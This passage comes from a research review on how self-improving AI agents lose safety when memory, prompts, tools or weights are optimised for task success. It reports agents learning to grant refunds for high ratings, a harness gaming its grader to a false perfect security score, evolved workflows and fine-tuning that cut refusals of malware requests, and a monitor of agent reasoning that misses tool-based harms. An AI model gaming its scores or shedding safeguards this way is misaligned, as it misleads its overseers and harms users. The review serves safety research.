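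To look for such cases, the researchers generated updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools with published improvement methods, including GEPA for prompts. They used Qwen3-32B as the model and included no attackers. For each user request and pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each update alone and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe in every configuration except the last and could still do the task with each update alone. For eligible pairs, they counted a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of its actions showed that the violation depended on the combination.

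They also tested triples, each of which requires eight configurations. A triple counted as a failure only if all seven smaller configurations were safe and the full combination was unsafe.

| Benchmark | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
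| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These 43 pairs and 18 triples show that approving each update separately is not enough. The failure rates are less informative, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. The AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of one refund calculation and a pool of 11 updates, with the same new tool in every pair, so a few bad combinations could account for many of the 22 failures. In Agent Security Bench, the researchers chose the new tools because using them could have serious consequences. The paper also reports no repeat runs of the same configuration, so an agent that occasionally misbehaves anyway might have caused some of the failures, although the researchers' reading of the action records makes this less likely.

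A gate that tests the whole harness runs both updates together when it evaluates the second. It can detect the failure only if a test task uses both, and even then capability-only selection would not count the unsafe action against the variant. With SHE, which retests the whole harness for safety and usefulness, 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures still remained.

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of tests. If memory, prompts and tools each contain ten entries, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine entries from different parts, and one new entry adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that works while the agent is running. After each update, it lists combinations that might interact, using records of earlier interactions and a small language model to filter the candidates. When an action uses every entry in a listed combination, a safety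 checker examines the action before it takes effect.

The monitor let through 2 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo, neither of the 2 on Agent-SafetyBench and 1 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. Checking every action let through 1 across the three benchmarks. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking them all. The agent completed about as many tasks with the monitor as with full checking. However, the checker used each benchmark's definition of a violation. Developers of a real agent would have to write their own, and the monitor cannot stop a harm that their definition omits.

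### When a hidden loss matters

Many hidden losses never lead to harm. The model may avoid the harm without being told to, as DeepSeek did when the researchers removed the confirmation rule from a customer-service agent. In two other tests without written safeguards, So and colleagues found the same. Hidden attacks succeeded in 6 of 240 runs on AgentDojo, and an agent handling private records leaked none of them in 72 runs. Deleting a rule in these settings has no effect until a model that behaves differently replaces the current one.

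A thin margin can also last a long time if later edits are audited well enough. In a projection of the AppWorld loops, adding 120 pairs of audit runs to each decision kept the chance of an unprotected harness near zero for 200 generations, even though the average margin fell to 1. The projection assumes the same model and the same pool of tasks throughout. A developer who can rely on both staying the same may reasonably prefer a simpler harness, since duplicate guardrails take time and make the agent harder to maintain.

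The value of a duplicate also depends on what kind of guardrail it is. If two guardrails each fail independently on 1% of attempts, both fail on only 0.01%. Two written rules are rarely that independent, because both work only if the model follows them, and a new model may follow neither. A path check in code keeps working when the model changes. Losing the path check from a harness that also has a written rule is therefore more serious than losing one of two written rules, even if both deletions lower the margin from 2 to 1.

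Hidden losses matter most for an agent that has access to something valuable, relies on written rules to protect it and may later run on a weaker model. They are also much easier to find once that model is available for testing. The harness with only the matching rule misused credentials in 57.5% of runs with Qwen3-30B, so running four trap tasks would reveal the misuse about 97% of the time. Developers can run this test during a 60-day notice period. If the switch happens mid-conversation, they have to test the fallback model beforehand.

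## What happens to safety when agents evolve for task success

Planted deletions show how a gate responds once someone proposes a harmful edit. Other researchers have let improvement methods write their own changes and then tested the agents' safety. In the strictest of these tests, variants compete and task success alone decides which ones continue. The three GEPA runs by So and colleagues used this design and kept every written credential rule. Two other experiments come close to this design. In the rest, no variants compete, and the agent stores what it learned from earlier tasks.

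### A workflow search that reduced refusals

In the AFlow experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, the agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and solved short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. AFlow started with a one-step workflow, in which the model writes an answer, and searched for better ones over 20 iterations. The researchers then tested the first and best workflows on 160 requests for malicious code, such as ransomware and spyware, from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

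| | First workflow | Best workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The best workflow looks harmless, and the search did not delete any guardrails. The workflow asks the model for three separate solutions, then uses another model call, the ensemble step, to combine them into one answer. The researchers found that this step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous. In one case, it chose a program with the full code for communicating with the attacker's server over one that only printed a message instead of contacting the server.

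If each of the three attempts independently ends in refusal with probability p, and the ensemble step returns a refusal only when all three do, the whole workflow refuses with probability p³. With p = 0.363 this is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. A model that refuses 99% of the time on a single attempt would still refuse 97% of the time in this workflow, so the effect is largest for models whose refusals are already unreliable.

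But repeated attempts at the same request are rarely independent. The researchers used a low temperature setting, which makes a model's answers vary little. If the three attempts always agreed, the ensemble step would leave the refusal rate at 36.3%. AFlow also rewrites prompts, so new wording may have contributed to the fall in refusals.

The ensemble step favours complete answers, which should raise the score on HumanEval and so lead the search to keep the step. HumanEval's programming problems include no harmful requests, so a complete answer is better than a stub or a refusal.

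When the researchers instructed the model to pay attention to safety during the ensemble step, the attack success rate fell to 77.5% and the refusal rate rose to 13.1%, still far below its original level. The instruction may have had limited effect because it comes after the model has written three answers, which may all be harmful.

With 160 requests, chance cannot explain the difference between the two workflows. But both workflows come from a single search, so the result doesn't show how often such searches reduce refusals. The starting agent also had weak guardrails, since it already complied with more than half of the requests.

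### Coding harnesses evolved for functionality

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich et al., 2026) compared loops with different objectives. One method it tested, Meta-Harness, summarises an agent's failures and rewrites the whole harness in response. Gemini 3.6 Flash both solved the tasks and proposed the edits.

The agents wrote code, which counted as functional if it passed its tests and as secure if it withstood a known exploit that the agents could not see while working. In SecRepoBench, they filled in missing pieces of real C or C++ projects, and in BaxBench they wrote the server side of web applications. For each benchmark, the researchers evolved the harness on one set of tasks and held out two others, one similar to the first and one different.

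The table shows what happened when the objective was functionality alone. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Tasks | Functional, before → after | Secure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, used in the search | 66.7% → 73.3% | 56.7% → 60.0% |
| SecRepoBench, new but similar | 73.3% → 73.3% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| SecRepoBench, new and different | 70.0% → 70.0% | 46.7% → 43.3% |
| BaxBench, used in the search | 60.7% → 71.4% | 50.0% → 53.6% |
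| BaxBench, new but similar | 62.4% → 64.3% | 50.0% → 53.6% |
| BaxBench, new and different | 57.1% → 60.7% | 46.4% → 39.3% |

Security rose slightly on the tasks used in the search and fell on three of the four new sets. Each set has only 28 or 30 tasks, so every change in security amounts to one or two tasks. Across all four new sets, secure solutions fell from about 61 to 57 out of 116, a drop that could easily be chance. When the objective also included security, the same loop produced slightly more secure solutions than the starting harness on all four new sets. This suggests the objective made a difference, although those gains were just as small.

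Yu and colleagues suggest that security is weak under functional feedback because the agent writes plausible code, declares it finished and stops. Nothing prompts it to add protections such as a check that the program stays within the bounds of an array. The agent is failing to add protections rather than removing existing ones. The starting harness was a simple loop that could read files, write files and run commands, so it had few guardrails to lose.

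The paper also describes an evolved harness that did clearly worse than the starting one on new SecRepoBench tasks. 35.0% of its solutions were both functional and secure, compared with 43.3% for the starting harness. The paper is inconsistent about what the evolved harness was optimised for. It discusses the result in relation to agents that see only functional feedback, which could suggest that the harness was optimised for functionality alone. Elsewhere it gives the same 35.0% for a run that used the full method's objective, which scores functionality and security together. The run labelled functionality-only reached about 43%, the same as the starting harness.

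In another run, the gate accepted any variant whose functional pass rate did not fall, and the proposer could read the grader's raw error output. The search ended with a perfect score for both functionality and security on its 30 tasks, but the researchers inspected the agent's code and found that it was not secure. The small security gains on search tasks in the table are therefore weak evidence that the evolved harnesses were any safer.

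### Experience that makes agents readier to act

An agent can also change by saving notes on its past work. The notes describe how to get tasks done, so earlier successes influence later behaviour even though no variants compete. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike in the self-training experiments in the next section.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* reports a test with SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 software bugs over three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests without these strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate rose less than the refusal rate fell, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because a quarter of the answers given with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

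The researchers then added an instruction telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. This restored more than a quarter of the lost refusals, raising the refusal rate to 66.9%, and reduced the attack success rate to 13.1%.

The prompt had other changes besides the notes. The original was one sentence telling the model that it was a helpful coding assistant. The new one also told it to learn from earlier successes, and put the malicious request after a body of text about software engineering. This comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the strategies weakened the refusals or whether any text of similar length would have done so.

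*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to harmful instructions after gathering experience only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. Across seven models and three safety benchmarks, the attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations, by at least 1.8 percentage points. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62% to 76% with Qwen3-32B.

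For five of the models, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the saved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the average attack success rates:

| Benchmark | No experience | Saved experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length alone therefore explains little of the effect. But the control doesn't show whether the experience had to come from successful tasks, because the extra instructions contained no examples of an agent acting. Notes on failed tasks might have had a similar effect.

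The researchers read the cases in which an agent had become unsafe. In most, the notes contained either a general procedure, such as opening something and then placing an object inside, or a step that was harmless in its original setting but not in the new one, such as lighting a flame. In up to 17% of cases on BrowserART and 39% on the household tasks, the notes mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could complete a harmful task that a technical error had previously blocked.

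An agent's attack success rate can rise because the agent has become more competent or because it has become less cautious, so it is useful to report the refusal rate as well. The AFlow and SE-Agent experiments included both measures, and refusals fell sharply in both.

The effect also grew with the amount of experience. When the agent used GPT-4o, retrieving more notes for each task made it less safe, and its safety had not recovered after more than 800 steps.

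Memory can also make an agent more cautious. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the stream and controlled what the agent remembered about them. The attack success rate rose further when the agent had records of completing these tasks. Records of refusing them largely prevented the rise, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Learning from customer ratings

Experience can also teach an agent a shortcut to high scores. *Your Agent May Misevolve* includes 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which the agent's memory listed past actions and how well each had scored. In one, a user reported being shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, which had earned good ratings before. On average, the models tested made such unsafe choices 71.8% of the time. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references lowered the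 rate to 51.4%. Without memory, the models made none.

The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the cases show that agents will follow a bad pattern but not that agents often acquire one. In a separate simulation, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct built its own memory by serving customers for 100 rounds. The researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly got much worse at round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had begun to link refunds with high ratings.

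Here the rating served as the fitness function, and a single lucky result was enough to establish a bad habit. Averaging over many agents could make this sudden change look like a gradual decline.

### Tools that agents write and reuse

Some agents save and reuse programs they have written. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second gave it a chance to reuse the tool where security mattered. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks an archive, and then receive an archive from an untrusted source. If a file name in that archive starts with `../`, unpacking it could overwrite something outside the intended folder.

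Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and the worst model did so in 76%. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool was vulnerable. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check when using it.

These figures have no baseline. A model that writes insecure code when it saves a tool may write equally insecure code when it starts from scratch, so the test doesn't show that reuse made the agents less safe. It does show how a mistake can persist, because an agent that reuses a tool repeats the omission instead of getting another chance to include the check when it writes new code.

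As a remedy, the researchers suggest scanning new tools for vulnerabilities before saving them and having a second model check them again at each reuse, but they did not test this. They tested a prompt for a related problem, in which agents import tools from public code repositories. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and instructed the models to assess each project's safety first. Without this instruction, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the altered projects. With it, the same model refused 69.0%.

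### Skills learned from harmful requests

Mao and colleagues studied skills, which are written procedures that agents save after a task. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The user wants the hook to send local configuration files to an outside address and asks the agent to save this as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that leaks the configuration files.

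The experiment covered 21 combinations of agent and improvement method, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. It used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated three malicious tasks with three related harmless ones, three times over, and the agent's skills were updated after every three tasks. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session, which kept only the saved skills.

All the combinations saved unsafe skills, but only 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 did harm there. Compared with agents that saved no skills, 15 of the combinations completed more harmless tasks during learning, and 17 did more harm on malicious tasks. A developer who ranked the methods by usefulness alone would have missed the increase in harm.

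The control is the most informative part for capability-only selection. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from an average of 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents remained about as useful. This suggests that learning from ordinary work rarely makes an agent cause harm during other ordinary work.

This result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became less safe after only harmless experience, because an agent can become more willing to carry out harmful requests without doing harm when nobody asks for it. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful instructions after that experience, while the new session here contained only harmless ones.

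One result makes the control less clear. When the researchers varied the number of malicious tasks for two of the combinations, those two did harm in 16.0% of new-session tasks with no malicious exposure, 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks and 41.3% after all nine. An average of 1.5% over all 21 combinations fits with 16.0% for these two only if the other 19 were at almost exactly zero.

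Mao and colleagues also built a remedy that works at two points. When the agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them, without adding any text. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk and retires those that lead to harm. They tested the remedy on an agent called OpenClaw with two improvement methods. The table gives averages for the new session.

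| Version | Tasks with harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, usefulness signals only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Full remedy | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Full remedy with usefulness checks | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The full remedy cut harm by 17.3 points but also made the agent less useful. The last version regained most of that usefulness by swapping in a repaired skill only if it still worked on a small set of harmless tasks.

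The method in the second row used the same machinery without any information about safety, but it still reduced harm by 13.3 points and made the agent much more useful. Managing skills by usefulness improved safety here, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about capability-only selection. This may be because a skill with an irrelevant harmful step is also a worse skill. But the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in 30.7% of tasks, compared with 35.3% without any remedy. Most of the unsafe text was still available, and a model that followed it more literally might have done more harm.

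### Ordinary pressure on personal assistants

The SEABench experiments by Das and colleagues are closer to everyday use because the agents learned only from ordinary tasks. The agents had access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The researchers built 48 sequences, each with five tasks to learn from and five safety tests, and ran them with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Within a sequence, an agent could update only its instructions, only its memory or only its tools.

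In the final 720 safety tests, the agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for identical agents without updates. The updated agents also had safety failures in 316 tests (43.9%), while the agents without updates had none.

The zero results from the design, because the researchers first selected tests that the agent without updates passed. They then revised each test up to five times, looking for a version that only the updated agent failed. Counting all 3,435 versions tried gives a fairer comparison. The updated agents failed 1,105 of these (32%), and the agents without updates failed 833 (24%). Only the updated agent failed in 514 cases, and only the agent without updates failed in 242. Updates therefore made failures more common in these tests, but the gap was about 8 points rather than 44, and even that gap comes from tests the researchers had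 revised to provoke failures.

In one example of a lost guardrail, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Other agents applied a rule that suited one task to all future tasks, and that rule then took priority over the original safety instructions.

Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. Tools were also harder to monitor. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to look for unresolved risks in Kimi's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs after changes to tools, compared with about 90% after changes to instructions or memory. An agent's reasoning may look entirely normal when the danger is in the code of a tool it calls.

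### Separating selection from change

Almost any change to a prompt can affect how often a model refuses. Comparing an agent before and after improvement therefore mixes the effect of editing it at all with the effect of keeping the edits that raised its score. Agents without updates, like those in SEABench, do not separate these effects, because they were neither edited nor selected for higher scores.

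Researchers could separate the effect of the edits from that of selection by adding a lineage with random acceptance. The same proposer would write the edits, and this lineage would keep as many of them as the scored one, but chosen at random. If safety fell equally in both lineages, the edits themselves would be responsible. Any further fall in the scored lineage would be due to selection. These two effects correspond to the edit and selection terms of the Price equation. None of the before-and-after tests described here included such a control.

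For a memory system, the equivalent would be to save notes from randomly chosen attempts, including failed ones. If those notes reduced refusals as much as notes from successful attempts do, the agent's success would not explain the drop in refusals.

An easier first step would be to test workflows from a search like AFlow's, which already produces many with known scores. Running 20 of them on the 160 RedCode-Gen requests would take 3,200 answers and show whether workflows with higher scores refuse less often. One search would not be enough to establish a pattern, because later workflows are built from earlier ones and share their features. Researchers would have to repeat the search several times and treat each search, not each request, as one observation.

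The cause of the safety loss affects which remedy to try first. If selection causes most of the loss, a developer can add safety to the score. If the proposer's edits weaken safety whatever the score rewards, the developer also needs to restrict what the proposer can change or give it different instructions.

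## When task reward changes the model itself

The agents in the previous section kept the same model weights and changed only their workflows, notes or tools. Developers also improve agents by training the model itself, and the model may then refuse less often even though nobody has edited a rule.

There are two main ways to do this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and small changes to the weights make high-scoring answers more likely.

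### Skills and refusals share weights

Models also learn to refuse through training, and later training on coding or search changes the same weights. Let J be the average task reward and R the refusal rate on harmful requests. A training step changes the weights by η∇J, where the gradient ∇J lists how much each weight affects the reward and η is a small step size. To a first approximation, the refusal rate then changes by

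ΔR ≈ η ∇J · ∇R.

The product is zero if the weights that affect the reward have no effect on refusals. Otherwise it can be positive or negative, and the reward contains nothing to correct a negative value.

A reviewer can read a harness edit such as "ask only if you cannot proceed" and restore the old wording. But a training step slightly changes up to billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule. Developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but they lose the skills it has learned since. They can also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, but this limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

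Training can also expose earlier losses in the harness, just as switching to a different model can.

### Models that write their own training tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model writes coding problems and solves them. The system checks the answers by running Python code, and the model needs no outside training data. The researchers compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. The first two columns show the share of safe answers to harmful requests, and the last shows refusals to write malicious code.

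| Starting model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench has only 400 requests, so the smallest drop on it could be due to chance. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, and all four models also became less safe on another benchmark.

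To see how the loss of safety developed, the researchers did their own 200-step training runs on the two 7B models and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas it collapsed suddenly in the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds. The published trend is a smoothed curve through noisy measurements, so it doesn't show that safety fell at every step.

The researchers found similar losses with two other methods. AgentGen generates simulated environments and trains a model on planning tasks in them. After this training, Llama 3.1 70B was less safe on the 2,000 cases of Agent-SafetyBench. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises on tasks that become harder as it improves. After this practice, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky situations, up from 39.5%.

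SEAgent had also become much better at using a computer, which could explain part of this increase. But it carried out some harmful instructions that the original agent had refused. The change varied by type of risk. Unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tests meant to tell people from bots.

The researchers then tried to repair the 7B base model with a short round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers. Its HarmBench score, which had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5% during self-training, rose to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 safe answers it had lost. Differences this small could be due to chance. The repair also required outside data, which Absolute-Zero is designed to do without.

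Models that start with high refusal rates can lose more. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) trained three small chat models for 500 steps with Absolute-Zero and with EVOL-RL, which trains a model on maths problems it has generated. With EVOL-RL, refusal rates fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate had fallen to 61.2%.

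### Training on harmless examples

Before these experiments, Qi and colleagues (2023) had reported that training chat models on harmless data could weaken their safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) notes that the effect was smaller than with data chosen to remove safety training.

Later work found the same problem in agents. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of web browsing or coding. All five then completed a larger share of harmful tasks, with increases of 9 to 43 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 2% to 22% on ordinary web tasks and from 24% to 62% on harmful ones.

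Some of this increase reflects greater skill rather than weaker refusals. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful web tasks (13%, up from 3%) but still completed four times as many. On the coding tests, however, refusals fell in all five models, including from 20% to 3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The first few words of an answer help to explain the loss. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on the web tests began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning on completed tasks made the model much more likely to open its answer by starting the task. When Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned model begin every answer with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22% to 10%. They then searched for openings that would preserve both refusals and task success, and the best reduced success by only about 2% on average.

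The effect also depends on which harmless examples the model sees. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmless records of tool use, and its rate of leaking information in a test scenario rose from 4.6% to 15.5%. Fine-tuning on ToolACE, a different set of tool-use examples, raised the rate only to 7.3%.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same kind of material. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions that the 7B coder had produced during Absolute-Zero training. The fine-tuned model's HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the pressure to optimise is the main cause of the loss. But the fine-tuned model lost more safety, even though reward was used only to choose the correct solutions.

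### Verifiable rewards

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can leave safety largely intact. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a maths answer is correct, with their starting models on 1,418 harmful prompts. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). In two models that other groups had fine-tuned on reasoning examples, it rose by 24.8 points.

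Their theory closely resembles the Price equation. Suppose each answer follows one of several patterns, and pattern r has a fixed chance g(r) of success and s(r) of being safe. Training maximises success minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal result, the frequency of each pattern is proportional to its original frequency times w(r) = exp(g(r)/β). Average safety therefore changes by

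Δs̄ = Cov(s, w)/E(w).

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with patterns of answers in place of variants. If safety and success are independent, safety stays the same. But if a model refuses half the time and only compliance earns a reward, a β of 0.5 reduces its refusal rate to 12%.

The formula treats each prompt separately, so a reward for maths has no effect on answers to harmful requests, which earn no reward. Training a real model on one prompt can change its answers to others because the same weights produce all of them. The theory leaves out this effect, so it cannot guarantee that the model will stay safe.

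The average result also combines changes in opposite directions. On the largest benchmark, the share of harmful answers fell by 10 and 25 percentage points in the two models trained from a maths model that had given harmful answers to 63% of prompts. It rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points in the other four. The largest increase, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is unlikely to be due to chance. The share rose much more in the two models fine-tuned from the same starting model, to 27.5% and 50.3%, but their training data was different, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

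### Safety training that persisted

Plaut's experiment provides different evidence that safety can survive. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, to test whether agents made dangerous mistakes on mostly legitimate requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but does not give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

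Plaut had expected to start with safe models and see helpfulness training make them less safe. All four starting models already scored poorly on safety, so they first went through safety training. Both stages used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Let S(safety), S(help) and S(safety, help) be the safety scores after training for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, and for safety followed by helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that persisted is

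[S(safety, help) − S(help)] / [S(safety) − S(help)].

This share averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across models and settings. A value of zero would mean that helpfulness training had undone the whole gain. When the two stages were reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain persisted.

The scoring may explain why safety lasted. In the training data, helpfulness and safety were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01), so favouring helpful behaviour should have had little effect on safety. An agent that offered the user clear options without acting typically scored 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, while an outright refusal scored zero. Helpfulness training therefore gave the models only a weak incentive to stop asking questions. On a benchmark that counts only finished tasks, an agent would get no credit for asking.

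Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety correlated with larger losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), even though the training data included behaviour that scored well on both.

### Losses that refusal tests miss

The choice of test can affect whether a model appears to have kept its safety. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, 2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless questions with a search engine, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. On ordinary tests with harmful requests, refusal scores stayed within a point of their original values, at about 92 out of 100 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. The trained Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of money laundering.

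The researchers then tested what happened when a model started a search before it could refuse. In this test, the trained models' search queries scored up to 69% lower on safety than the original models' queries. The trained models often made several harmful searches in a row. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on harmless questions rose as safety on this test fell. Yang and colleagues explain that training rewards searches that closely match the question, while safe behaviour depends on rewording harmful questions.

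### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Training | Safety at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Absolute-Zero) | Reinforcement learning | Moderate | 4.5 to 7.8 points fewer safe answers on HarmBench |
| Liu and colleagues (EVOL-RL) | Reinforcement learning | High | 23 to 29 points fewer refusals |
| Cho and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Low to high | 3 points fewer harmful answers on average |
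| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | High | Refusals unchanged, but less safe once a search had begun |
| Hahm and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Low to moderate | 9 to 43 points more harmful tasks completed |
| Plaut | Preference optimisation | Raised by safety training | 84% of the safety gain kept |

How safe a model was before training explains part of the disagreement. A maths model that often gives harmful answers has room to improve, while a chat model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has almost none and can easily get worse. The type of harm also matters. On a legitimate task, asking a question can make an agent both safer and more helpful, whereas refusing a harmful request means not completing the task.

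Fine-tuning on fixed examples generally appears riskier than reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to verifiable rewards, but these cannot fully explain it, because safety also weakened when Absolute-Zero checked its answers by running code and when Yang and colleagues compared answers with known ones. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early and penalised movement away from the starting model. Early stopping may have limited the loss of safety. The penalty seems less likely to have helped, because it was very weak (β at 0.001 or less) and Yang and colleagues' method included one too.

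For a clearer test, researchers could train copies of one chat model with each method, on the same tasks, until all the copies reached the same task score. They could then give every copy both ordinary refusal tests and tests in which it has already begun to act.

### Anchoring a safety circuit

Liu and colleagues tried to preserve refusals by limiting how much training could change a small part of the model's internal activity. They first used a tool called a transcoder to separate this activity into many components, or features. For a feature with activity f, they estimated its contribution to refusing request x as

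α = f · ∂ log π(refusal | x)/∂f,

where π is the probability of refusal. A feature scores highly if it is active and a small increase in its activity makes refusal much more likely. The features that scored highly across three sets of harmful prompts form the "safety circuit", between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features.

The researchers switched off the circuit in Llama to check that it affects refusals. The refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features moved the rate by no more than about 8 percentage points.

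During training, the method compares the circuit's activity on 64 sample inputs with its activity in the original model. It maximises

task reward − λD,

where D measures how far the circuit's activity has moved and λ sets the strength of the constraint. The other features can change freely.

The researchers compared this method with unconstrained training and with an explicit safety reward, in which a separate model penalises unsafe answers. Under unconstrained training, task performance rose while refusals fell to roughly 70% to 75%. The safety reward slowed the fall but also reduced the gains in task performance. With the anchored circuit, refusals stayed above 95%, and performance rose about as much as in unconstrained training. The comparison used only one safety reward model, so a better one might narrow the gap.

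The anchored method also worked in longer training and with a larger model:

| Model and training | Refusals, unconstrained | Refusals, anchored | Task score, unconstrained | Task score, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

Liu and colleagues also prove that refusals can change only slightly if the circuit's activity stays close to the original. The proof assumes that refusals depend mainly on the circuit, but Llama still refused almost half of harmful requests with the circuit switched off. Other parts of the model must therefore contribute to refusals, and training can change those parts too.

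The downside of the constraint is also unclear, because the paper gives its strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In tests with Llama, a strength of 0.5 kept refusals at only about 90%. A strength of 0.8 raised them above 95%, but the model also refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

Yang and colleagues used a related method for their search models. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates harmful searches from harmless ones, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when a search moved towards the harmful end. Training on harmless questions with this penalty restored the original level of safety with little loss of accuracy. They measured safety with the same test that had revealed the problem, and did not try attacks designed to get around the penalty. Liu and colleagues measured refusals of direct requests, the kind of test that had shown no loss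 of safety in the search models.

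## Adding safety to the score

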